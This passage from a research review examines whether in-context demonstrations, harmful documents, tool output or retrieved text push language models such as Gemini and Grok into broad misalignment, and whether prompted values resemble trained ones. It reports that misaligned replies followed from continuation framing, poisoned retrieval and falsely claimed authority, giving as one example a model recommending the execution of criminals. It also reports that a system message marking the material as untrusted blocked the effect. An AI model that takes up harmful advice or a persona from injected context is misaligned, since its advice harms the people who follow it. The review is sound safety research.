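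A request to continue did not cause misalignment without harmful documents. In another experiment, the researchers wrote safe versions of the documents, matched in length to within two words, and combined both the harmful and safe versions with either a neutral instruction or a request to continue. On the strict questions, harmful documents with a request to continue produced 54.3% misalignment in both finance and sports. With the neutral instruction, they produced 0% in finance and 1.4% in sports. Safe documents produced none, with or without the request.

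Simple obedience could explain this result, because a model that follows instructions would give good or bad advice depending on which it was asked to imitate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. The 30-point gap in the main experiment is harder to explain as obedience, since the demonstrations there came with no request to imitate them.

The researchers also tested whether it matters who appears to have written the harmful text. They placed it either in earlier assistant turns or in a tool's output, and ended the conversation with or without a request to continue. The table gives rates on the 35 trait-eliciting questions, with 105 replies per condition. Grok 4.1 is a model from xAI.

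| Model and subject | Assistant turns: neutral | Assistant turns: continue | Tool output: neutral | Tool output: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request wherever the harmful text came from. Grok followed it when the text looked like its own earlier replies, but almost never when it looked like tool output. In one tool-output case, Grok declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation for criminals, whereas it had recommended executing them all when the same prompt presented the text as its own replies. The difference between Grok's results in the two conditions is large, but it is based on only three sets of examples and falls just short of the usual significance threshold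 after correction for multiple tests.

When the assistant's own history contained eight harmful replies and nothing asked the model to continue, Gemini's misalignment rate was at most 4.8%. On the same 35 questions, the rate was above 50% when the demonstrations were written out as a block of text with a space for the next answer. These figures come from separate experiments, so other differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap. But they suggest that a real conversation with some bad advice in its history is much less likely to cause broad misalignment than a prompt built as a list of examples.

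A system message can also block the tendency to continue. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of request, one that plainly asked Gemini to continue the harmful pattern and one that falsely claimed special authority. Without a system message, 40.0% to 56.2% of replies were misaligned. With the same user messages and a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence, the rate was 0 out of 105 in all four combinations of request and subject. In a separate check, Gemini could still extract a code from the marked material in all 64 attempts, so it was not simply ignoring the text. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get round the system message, and an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

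A last experiment used retrieval, where software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Half the documents in the collection were harmful. With neutral framing, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When asked to follow the documents' behaviour, it gave unsafe answers to 18.8% and 54.5%. These answers were on the documents' own subject, which is only the second rung of the ladder. Broad misalignment was rarer in finance, at 4.5% of coherent replies with the request and none with neutral framing, a difference that could be due to chance. In sports, 11 of 22 coherent replies were broadly misaligned with the request, but 22 replies are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

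A second human check covered 80 replies from the role, system-message and retrieval experiments. The rater confirmed all 14 replies that the model judge had called misaligned and found 20 more, all from conditions that asked the model to continue, so the high rates in these experiments are probably underestimates. The rater found no misaligned replies among those sampled from the neutral and protected conditions.

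### Models and doses with no effect

Gemini was by far the most susceptible model. In a full test with 128 replies per condition, 10.9% of Grok's replies were misaligned after financial demonstrations, 12.5% after false beliefs, and none after documents. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the rate was 6.2% after false beliefs and indistinguishable from zero after financial demonstrations.

Neither demonstrations nor documents produced any misaligned replies in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5. But this was a quick screen with only 32 replies in each condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, which is close to Grok's rate. The screen rules out an effect as large as Gemini's in these three models, but not a small one.

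There is more negative evidence from older open-weight models. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen and Mistral models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using 8, 64 or 128 examples. Most rates were at or near zero. The highest was 9.6%, for Qwen3-32B after 128 sports demonstrations, but documents gave 7.7% in the same model, so demonstrations had no clear advantage. These models mostly refused to answer or became incoherent. Failing to imitate is therefore not always a sign of good values, since a model may fail because it has become incoherent.

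Gemini's response to dose also differs from the S-shaped curve in the persona experiment. The table shows the share of coherent replies that were misaligned.

| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

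Two examples of bad financial advice had as much effect as eight, and 64 had much less. Refusals rose as the prompt grew, plausibly because a safety-trained model can more easily recognise a long run of reckless advice as an attack. The effect of false beliefs, which look less dangerous, did not fall as steeply. However, these tests used only one set of examples for each subject, and Liu and colleagues point out that the decline could come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt.

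A developer who tested with only 64 examples would have measured a rate of about 8% and missed that it was five times as high with two examples.

### A change of character or pattern-following?

Marks and colleagues' persona selection account offers a simple explanation of why bad behaviour spreads. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises it, post-training makes the model more likely to play the helpful assistant but doesn't eliminate the other characters it learned to play in pre-training. Reckless financial advice is more likely to come from a reckless character, who will probably give bad advice about loneliness too. In one control that fits this account well, Liu and colleagues replaced the examples with a description of a misaligned persona, and Gemini's rate of broad misalignment was 68.8% in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version.

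Harmless demonstrations can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models biographical questions with answers that were true of Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace near the German border or a favourite kind of music, none of which identified him on its own. After about six of these examples, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time when asked for its name, parents or year of birth. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions, about topics such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of the extra questions gave the model little opportunity to express the persona.

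These demonstrations contained nothing harmful to copy, so the model must have inferred something that connected the facts and used it to answer questions about ethics. The effect also did not occur where there was no character to infer. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on the same kinds of data had changed the persona in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, the earlier work that Berczi and colleagues followed.

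The identity curve had the S shape that the Bayesian account predicts, and the effect appeared in two other open-weight models, Qwen3 Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B. Liu and colleagues' failure to find broad misalignment in open-weight models may therefore be due more to refusals than to a lack of spread, since a safety-trained model has no reason to refuse harmless biographical facts. The two studies used different models, so this is only a guess.

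There is good reason to doubt that the model's character has changed in any deeper sense. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, Llama remarked that the questions seemed to describe a particular person and discussed what that person would think. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that persona induction from context is "largely role-play". They still think it is related to persona selection, because many models take up the character's typical behaviour. Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuning makes a persona less like role-play, but they have not yet reported those experiments in detail.

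The role can also be switched on and off with formatting, which suggests that the demonstrations don't change the model's character as a whole. Berczi and colleagues mixed the Hitler facts with ordinary answers from an AI assistant and put tags around the Hitler facts only. The model then claimed to be Hitler almost every time a question had tags and stayed closer to the usual assistant when it had none. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

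However, fine-tuned models can be just as sensitive to cues, so if that sensitivity rules out a change of character, it may rule one out after fine-tuning as well. *Conditional misalignment* found that some models which seemed well behaved after attempts to remove their misalignment still misbehaved when a question contained cues from their training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 good training examples realigned a misaligned model, and the paper suggests that both the misalignment and the recovery are brittle and superficial.

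Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an "evil persona". They measured how far each of several hundred test questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal state before training. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on nearer questions, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They argue that a general change of character should affect near and distant questions alike. They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of inducing evil behaviour through the prompt.

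| Method | Average harmfulness (0 to 100) | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil demonstrations | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning and prompting work differently, but the comparison is not a fair test of demonstrations. The eight examples were evil answers to broad questions, so the experiment didn't test whether behaviour spreads from narrow examples. It also seems to have measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen, and there is no reason why behaviour learned from eight other examples should fade with distance from that code. A better comparison would measure distance from the demonstrations. The closest to this is Liu and colleagues' strict question set, where misalignment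 was hardly lower on unrelated subjects. That is a crude measure of distance, but it suggests a broad role more than a habit limited to subjects like those demonstrated.

Other evidence suggests that prompting and fine-tuning share side effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that bringing out one trait also shifted untargeted traits. Of the methods it compared, system prompts and ordinary fine-tuning had the most similar patterns of side effects, with a correlation of 0.58. The paper calls the persona selection account "directionally correct" but found the side effects hard to predict.

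Liu and colleagues looked for an internal cause of the misaligned behaviour in gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They found a direction in the model's internal state that stood out when harmful content came with a request to continue it. But pushing the model along that direction did not make it more misaligned, and pushing it the opposite way had no more effect than some of the control directions did. They therefore treat the direction only as a correlate of the behaviour.

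"Pattern-following" and "change of character" can both describe what happened, because a model that continues a pattern still has to infer what the pattern is. Eight pieces of reckless financial advice could be examples of bad tips about money, of reckless advice in general, or of how a reckless person talks. Gemini evidently continued something broader than tips about money. But the behaviour almost disappeared when a label, a system message or a change of layout stopped presenting the examples as something to continue. Gemini most likely took on a general role because the prompt looked like a request for one. That is a shallower change than a new set of values, but the advice can do just as much harm to someone who follows it, for example by cutting off their family.

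### Do good demonstrations spread as widely?

Fine-tuning on narrow good examples can bring out a generally good character, just as narrow bad examples can bring out a generally bad one. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Mistral model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They used 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The good responses followed one of four written sets of principles, three based on traditions in ethics and one on obedience to humans.

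All the narrowly trained models became safer on a general benchmark of harmful requests, and they improved even on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. They also picked up some of the outlook behind the examples. For instance, a model trained on narrow consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about inviolable moral rules. Some sets of principles generalised better than others, and those that worked best after broad training did not always generalise best from narrow training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, where rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour across different domains and under adversarial prompts.

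There is much less evidence for demonstrations in the prompt. Dai and Patel (2026) found in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that adding harmless examples to harmful ones made two of four models less likely to comply with harmful requests, had no clear effect on a third and slightly increased compliance in the fourth. Liu and colleagues' safe documents can't settle the question because Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was already zero without them.

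A well-behaved assistant has plenty of room to get worse but almost none to improve, so any test on such a model would make bad behaviour seem to spread more widely than good, even if the two spread equally well. A fair comparison would need a model with a mediocre default, such as Del Pinal and colleagues' Mistral model before its safety training. Researchers would show it either eight careful or eight reckless answers about money, then ask it about moving abroad. No such comparison appears to have been published.

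## Do demonstrations change a model's values, or only its wording and stated opinions?

Good demonstrations can change a base model's behaviour a lot, because no post-training has already shaped it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested whether a few examples could turn a base model into an assistant. One group concluded that post-training mostly changes style. If so, demonstrations that reproduce the effects of post-training may also change little more than style.

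### Three examples and an assistant's manner

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three questions with carefully written answers. The answers open warmly, list their points and close with a summary. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant refuses but suggests other ways to deal with the theft.

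OpenAI models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template, 3.18 with three plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Meta's post-trained version of the same model scored 4.47. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B beat its post-trained version, 4.63 to 4.44.

Most of the prompt's effect came from its examples. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the prompt with different parts removed. Llama-2-70B scored 4.83 with the whole prompt, 4.73 with the examples alone, and 3.81 with everything except the examples.

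Lin and colleagues studied what post-training changes by having post-trained models write replies and checking which token the base model would have chosen at each point. For Llama-2-7B, the base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the token was among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly ones like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which structure a reply or begin a refusal, and rarely words that carried facts.

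These percentages overstate the case that only style changes. At each point, the base model was continuing a reply begun by the post-trained model, and once a reply starts with "I cannot", even a base model will probably refuse. The count also gives every token the same weight, although a single "cannot" can decide whether someone gets dangerous instructions. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97. When a model refuses a request it would otherwise have met, the substance of its answer has changed, which is the second rung of the ladder.

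### Where the examples fall short of training

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades, from 1 to 10, a model's replies to a question and a follow-up.

| Model | URIAL: first question | Post-trained: first question | URIAL: follow-up | Post-trained: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
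| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two models, which Lin and colleagues had tested, did slightly better with URIAL on the first question. The newer models did worse, by 1.0 to 1.3 points on that question and by 2.4 to 4.0 points on the follow-up.

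One reason is that URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below 7.73. When they added more single-turn examples instead, scores on the first question levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, while follow-up scores kept falling until they were lower than with no examples.

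Fine-tuning on the same single-turn examples improved the follow-up scores, so only fine-tuning produced a change that carried over to a longer conversation. This is good evidence that demonstrations can have a shallower effect than training. Demonstrations are far more data-efficient, though. On the first question, Llama-3.1-8B needed at least 2,000 fine-tuning examples to match 20 to 30 examples in the prompt.

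Some of URIAL's apparent success came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which make the model always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Even so, models learn more than a writing style from the examples. With six good examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first question. Zhao and colleagues then shifted the answers by one place, so that each question was paired with a polite, well-organised answer to a different question. The score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 that the model scored with no examples. When they deleted the questions and kept the answers, the model scored 6.98, so the damage came from the mismatch. The model had apparently learned that answers needn't fit their questions.

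MT-Bench measures how useful replies are, which is only loosely related to values. Opinions and choices are better evidence.

### Stated beliefs and actions after a debate

Geng and colleagues studied the effects of arguments and documents rather than demonstrations. They asked a model the same questions before and after it took part in a debate, faced persuasion, read a long text or did research on the web.

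The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In one dilemma, street artists plan a loud performance about surveillance but lack some of the permits. The researchers measured stated belief by having the model choose between a statement for allowing the show and one against it. To measure action, they cast the model as a city official and asked what it would decide. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which statement the decision reflected.

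The table shows how often the answers changed. In the persuasion columns, the persuading model relied on facts and research.

| Model | Beliefs after debate | Actions after debate | Beliefs after persuasion | Actions after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
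| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 appeared to change its opinions more readily than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do the reverse. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because models often give different answers to the same question, and Geng and colleagues report no control in which a model answered the same question twice with nothing in between. If a model chooses one of two sides with probability p each time, two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for a model with an 80% preference.

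This formula never gives more than 50%, so chance alone can't explain GPT-5's 72.7% after persuasion. It could explain the 54.7% after debate only if GPT-5 had been choosing almost at random on every question, which is very unlikely. The other figures are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40% of its actions, but a model that chose its preferred option 72% of the time would change as many without any debate. The researchers chose questions on which different companies' models often disagree, and a single model's answers to these probably vary too. Decisions may also be noisier than beliefs, since the model writes them freely and a second model has to classify them. The gap between Claude's beliefs and actions may therefore be mostly a difference in noise.

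Other results suggest that stated beliefs and actions respond differently to persuasion. Geng and colleagues compared debate with five persuasion techniques, including appeals to empathy and to respected leaders. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the choice of technique clearly affected stated beliefs, but they detected no effect on actions. Stated beliefs shifted early in the conversation, while changes in action became more common over ten rounds.

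Demonstrations might have a stronger effect than debate. In a debate, the model's early speeches defend its original view, and carryover from them should work against any change. A history filled with demonstrations of the opposite view would contain no such defence.

### Opinions after reading

In the reading experiments, models summarised texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on political topics such as gun control. The tasks that measured their actions gave them tools. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint, where it could list applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. GPT-5-mini classified a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But the applicant in the example had no documents, so a denial might show only that the model was following the rules of the job.

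Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs, the most of any model. Geng and colleagues tested whether shifts like this were greater than zero. That test is too easy to pass, because a rate of change can't be negative and chance reversals alone will make it positive. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its actions whatever it read, whether Karl Marx or Edmund Burke. A model that chose its preferred action 80% to 87% of the time on each question would change that many by chance.

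Chance can't explain Grok's results, which depended heavily on the text. Grok changed 70.3% of its actions after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* and 10.3% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its ratings moved away from its original side by an average of 45 to 56 points after four of the conservative works, and by little more than a point after any of the seven progressive ones. The progressive works therefore act as a rough control for the effect of reading a long text and answering again. They don't fairly test whether progressive arguments persuade, because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move that way.

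It is less clear that Grok had come to hold conservative views. It had just written a summary meant to capture the spirit of the book, and may have kept answering in the book's voice. In a smaller test with three conservative works and ten survey topics, Geng and colleagues found that Grok changed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and still changed 90% when 200 of the sentences most relevant to the topic were blanked out. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. But Grok also changed 77% of its answers when it saw only the ten most relevant sentences, so a little specific information produced most of the effect.

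### Reading a trait from the internal state

Looking inside a model might help to distinguish a new disposition from a borrowed voice. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure traits such as sycophancy or evil in a model's internal state. Later studies describe the recipe:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it.
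2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard weak cases. *Persona Matters* (2026) required a score of at least 50 both for the intended behaviour and for coherence.
4. The researchers average the model's internal state over the replies of each kind and subtract one average from the other.

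```
v  =  mean state (replies with the trait)  −  mean state (replies with its opposite)

reading  =  (h · v) / |v|
```

The vector v is a direction in the model's internal state, and each layer has its own. The reading measures how far a new state h lies along that direction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this method to map 240 traits.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) took readings both at the last token of the prompt and as an average over the reply. The reading at the last prompt token is more useful for prediction, because it is available before the model writes anything. To apply it to demonstrations, a tester could give a model many different sets of eight examples of flattery, take a reading after each set, and check whether higher readings go with more flattering replies. Varying the number of examples, for instance from 0 to 2, 8 and 32, would be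 less informative. The readings and the flattery would probably both rise with the number of examples, so a strong correlation might show only that the vector tracks that number. If the correlation also appeared across sets of the same size, the vector would be measuring something that the number of examples alone doesn't determine.

Accurate prediction still wouldn't show that the model had acquired the trait. The vector comes from replies the model wrote when instructed by a system prompt to behave in a certain way, so a high reading means the model's state resembles the one it has when following such an instruction. The top rung of the ladder requires a resemblance to the real trait, which for a language model presumably means behaviour that comes from training and needs no prompt.

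### Trained values and prompted values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared these two cases directly. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, such as benevolence, power and security, and about 26,000 real questions that people had asked chatbots. A model answered each question once with no system prompt and once with a prompt telling it to prioritise a particular value. For each value and condition, the researchers took the model's average internal state in replies that expressed the value and subtracted its average state in replies that didn't. This gave them an "intrinsic" vector and a "prompted" vector for each value.

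The two vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions, and adding either to the model's state made it express the value more. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by an average of 1.74 points and the prompted ones by 2.21. After the researchers removed the part the two vectors shared, the rest of the intrinsic vector raised scores by only 0.47 points, while the rest of the prompted vector still raised them by 1.62.

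The prompted vectors differed from the intrinsic ones in a similar direction for all ten values, so much of the difference was not specific to any one value. Pushing the model in this shared direction also made it better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation. Han and colleagues conclude that a prompt engages some of the same mechanisms as a trained value and also makes the model more compliant in general.

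If that is right, a model with a prompted value is partly expressing the value and partly following an instruction. The evidence is mixed, however. When the model answered the questionnaire in its own words, the remainders of the two vectors had nearly equal effects (0.48 and 0.52 points on a ten-point scale), so the larger difference might appear only when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers.

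The experiment also used explicit instructions. Demonstrations don't tell the model to do anything, so they might produce less of the compliance component. But continuation framing had a large effect on Gemini's misalignment, which suggests that a model can treat a set of examples as an implied request. Computing the same vectors for demonstrations of benevolent or power-seeking answers would help settle this.

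Vectors may also miss some of what demonstrations provide. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering a model with a vector for a public figure such as Marie Curie could change its style but couldn't supply facts about her life. Demonstrations can supply such facts, as the biographical answers about Hitler did.

### Does a model have values apart from its contexts?

All these tests assume that a model has values for demonstrations to change. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case that it does. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

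```
P(x preferred to y)  =  Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if x's utility is one unit higher than y's and both spreads are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 92% of the time.

Random choices would not fit such a scheme, because a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the researchers varied how they presented a comparison. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that these become more coherent as models grow.

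Part of this decisiveness may come from the format, which allowed only the answers "A" and "B". *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared 24 models' stated preferences between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with their choices in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract comparisons also allowed the answers "equal" and "depends", models chose one of these at least 48% of the time. Excluding those comparisons made the remaining preferences better predictors of the models' choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the ranking of values it stated and the ranking implied by its choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models may therefore have some firm preferences and many others that appear only when a question forces a choice.

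Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its system prompt. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, including for every Claude model they tested. Stating values in the context is evidently not enough to make a model act on them.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against stable values. A model can make coherent choices in one setting and different but equally coherent choices in another. Mazeika and colleagues had varied only superficial features of the prompt, such as wording and language. Trhlik and colleagues used a similar method on five models and 50 outcomes, but had each model choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

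The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which models traded one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest across the five settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when the setting was a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when the setting was a news article, a Reddit post or no stated task.

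Some of these figures make the instability look greater than it is. The 60.8% is the share of outcomes that changed in at least one of ten comparisons. In individual comparisons, the share was 21.9%, and the average change was 2.5 places out of 50. The factor of 2.47 is the difference between the two most extreme of five settings, while the typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55. But random variation isn't the main explanation for the instability. In a related experiment on how Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the amount of randomness.

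The results also don't show that the model's own preferences changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would say, just as a novelist can write a cruel character without becoming cruel. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. They claim only that the choices depend on context, which is true in either case.

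*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that describing a situation to a model shifts the values it expresses in a consistent direction. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) finds that a role or an instruction readily changes models' priorities, but that some values are harder to redirect than others. The evidence so far fits the view that models have stable broad priorities, such as preferring to save lives over receiving money, but that their exact trade-offs depend on the task.

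If a model has values that exist apart from any context, demonstrations that changed those values should change its choices in much the same way across tasks. Demonstrations that only led it to play a role should lose much of their effect when the task changes. If values exist only relative to a context, there is no underlying set for demonstrations to change. Eight examples are then one more feature of the context, and their effect could be large in a Reddit post and absent in a news article. The plain question with no stated task would be no better than other settings at revealing what the model "really" values. In Trhlik and colleagues' utility experiment, it was the second most unusual of the five settings, after Reddit.

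A researcher could test these predictions by measuring a model's utilities with and without eight reckless demonstrations, in several writing tasks and a task with tools. Suppose the demonstrations halved the value the model places on a human life relative to money in every task. That change would be larger than the typical difference between two settings, and its consistency would be good evidence that something like a value had changed. If the halving appeared in only one task, the demonstrations would have changed how the model does that task.

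## Does the effect fade as the conversation gets longer?

If eight demonstrations only change how a model does the task at hand, the change may disappear when the conversation moves to another task. Nearly all the research on this kind of fading is about instructions and assigned personas. Unlike an instruction, a demonstration doesn't include a request to keep doing something, so its effect might be expected to fade faster, but few researchers have tested this.

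### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To measure drift from that prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer. For the French prompt, the score was how likely the answer was to be in French.

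The experiment used 100 system prompts, covering characters, formats, languages, multiple-choice answers and facts to memorise, with scores averaged over 200 conversations. Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds of conversation with another chatbot. It also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it had never seen. For example, a model became more joyful when its partner was always joyful.

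That second result is closer to demonstrations, because the model could only have picked up the behaviour from examples in the partner's messages. The conversations therefore contained competing examples as well as more text. Li and colleagues repeated the test without a system prompt for the partner and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift.

### Attention to the system prompt

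Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its instructions. Before a model writes a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The attention share of the system prompt is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

```
π(t)  =  α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)
```

Here α(t,i) is the weight on token i when the text is t tokens long, and s is the length of the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, the system prompt's share would be s/t. A 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000, and its share would fall slightly with each new token.

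The measured share of attention on the system prompt instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. This suggests that the system prompt loses very little attention when the model writes a long reply, but a lot when someone else adds new text. Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation in an idealised proof, where a model's own tokens stay within a narrow region of its internal space and outside text widens that region.

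The evidence linking attention to drift is much weaker than the evidence for the drift itself. The drift result comes from the 70-billion-parameter model, but the attention result comes from one head of the 7-billion-parameter version, in 12 conversations. Li and colleagues write that they had observed "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They then developed a method that increases attention to the system prompt as the model runs, and it balanced stability and general performance better than two alternatives. This is better evidence that attention matters, but extra attention to an instruction might help a model follow it whatever caused the drift.

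Attention is also an unreliable measure of influence. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts with twelve demonstrations and found that the model attended more to the later ones. Other things being equal, the last demonstration received about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention weight as the first. But changing the order of the demonstrations made no difference to their average effect, because other components of the model cancelled the advantage. Early demonstrations in a long conversation could therefore keep their influence even if they receive less attention.

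### Fifty turns of rules

More recent studies disagree about how quickly models stop following instructions. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found a large decline. They extracted rules such as "All responses must be snarky" from real chatbot conversations and discarded those that models tend to follow unasked. They then simulated 50-turn conversations in which users with various jobs and interests asked about their day. A turn counted as a success only if the reply followed every rule in force.

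The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, on average across 11 models and for the best one.

| How the rules arrived | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the fading, because the first turn tests one rule and the last tests three. A model that followed each rule 85% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on 85% of turns with one rule and 61% with three, even if the effect didn't fade. The number of rules can also grow in the random condition, which may account for part of the 27%.

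The condition with one rule avoids this problem, but when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest part, which could include the rule. Dropping text can't explain the losses in the random condition, where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Since the two conditions have different flaws but show similar losses, some real fading seems very likely.

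When a new rule replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. The earlier decline therefore came from how long ago the rule had appeared, or from what had happened since, and not from longer conversations making the models worse at following rules in general. After the new rule, accuracy fell faster than it had after the first, possibly because the history now contained replies that followed a different rule.

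### Twelve turns with almost no change

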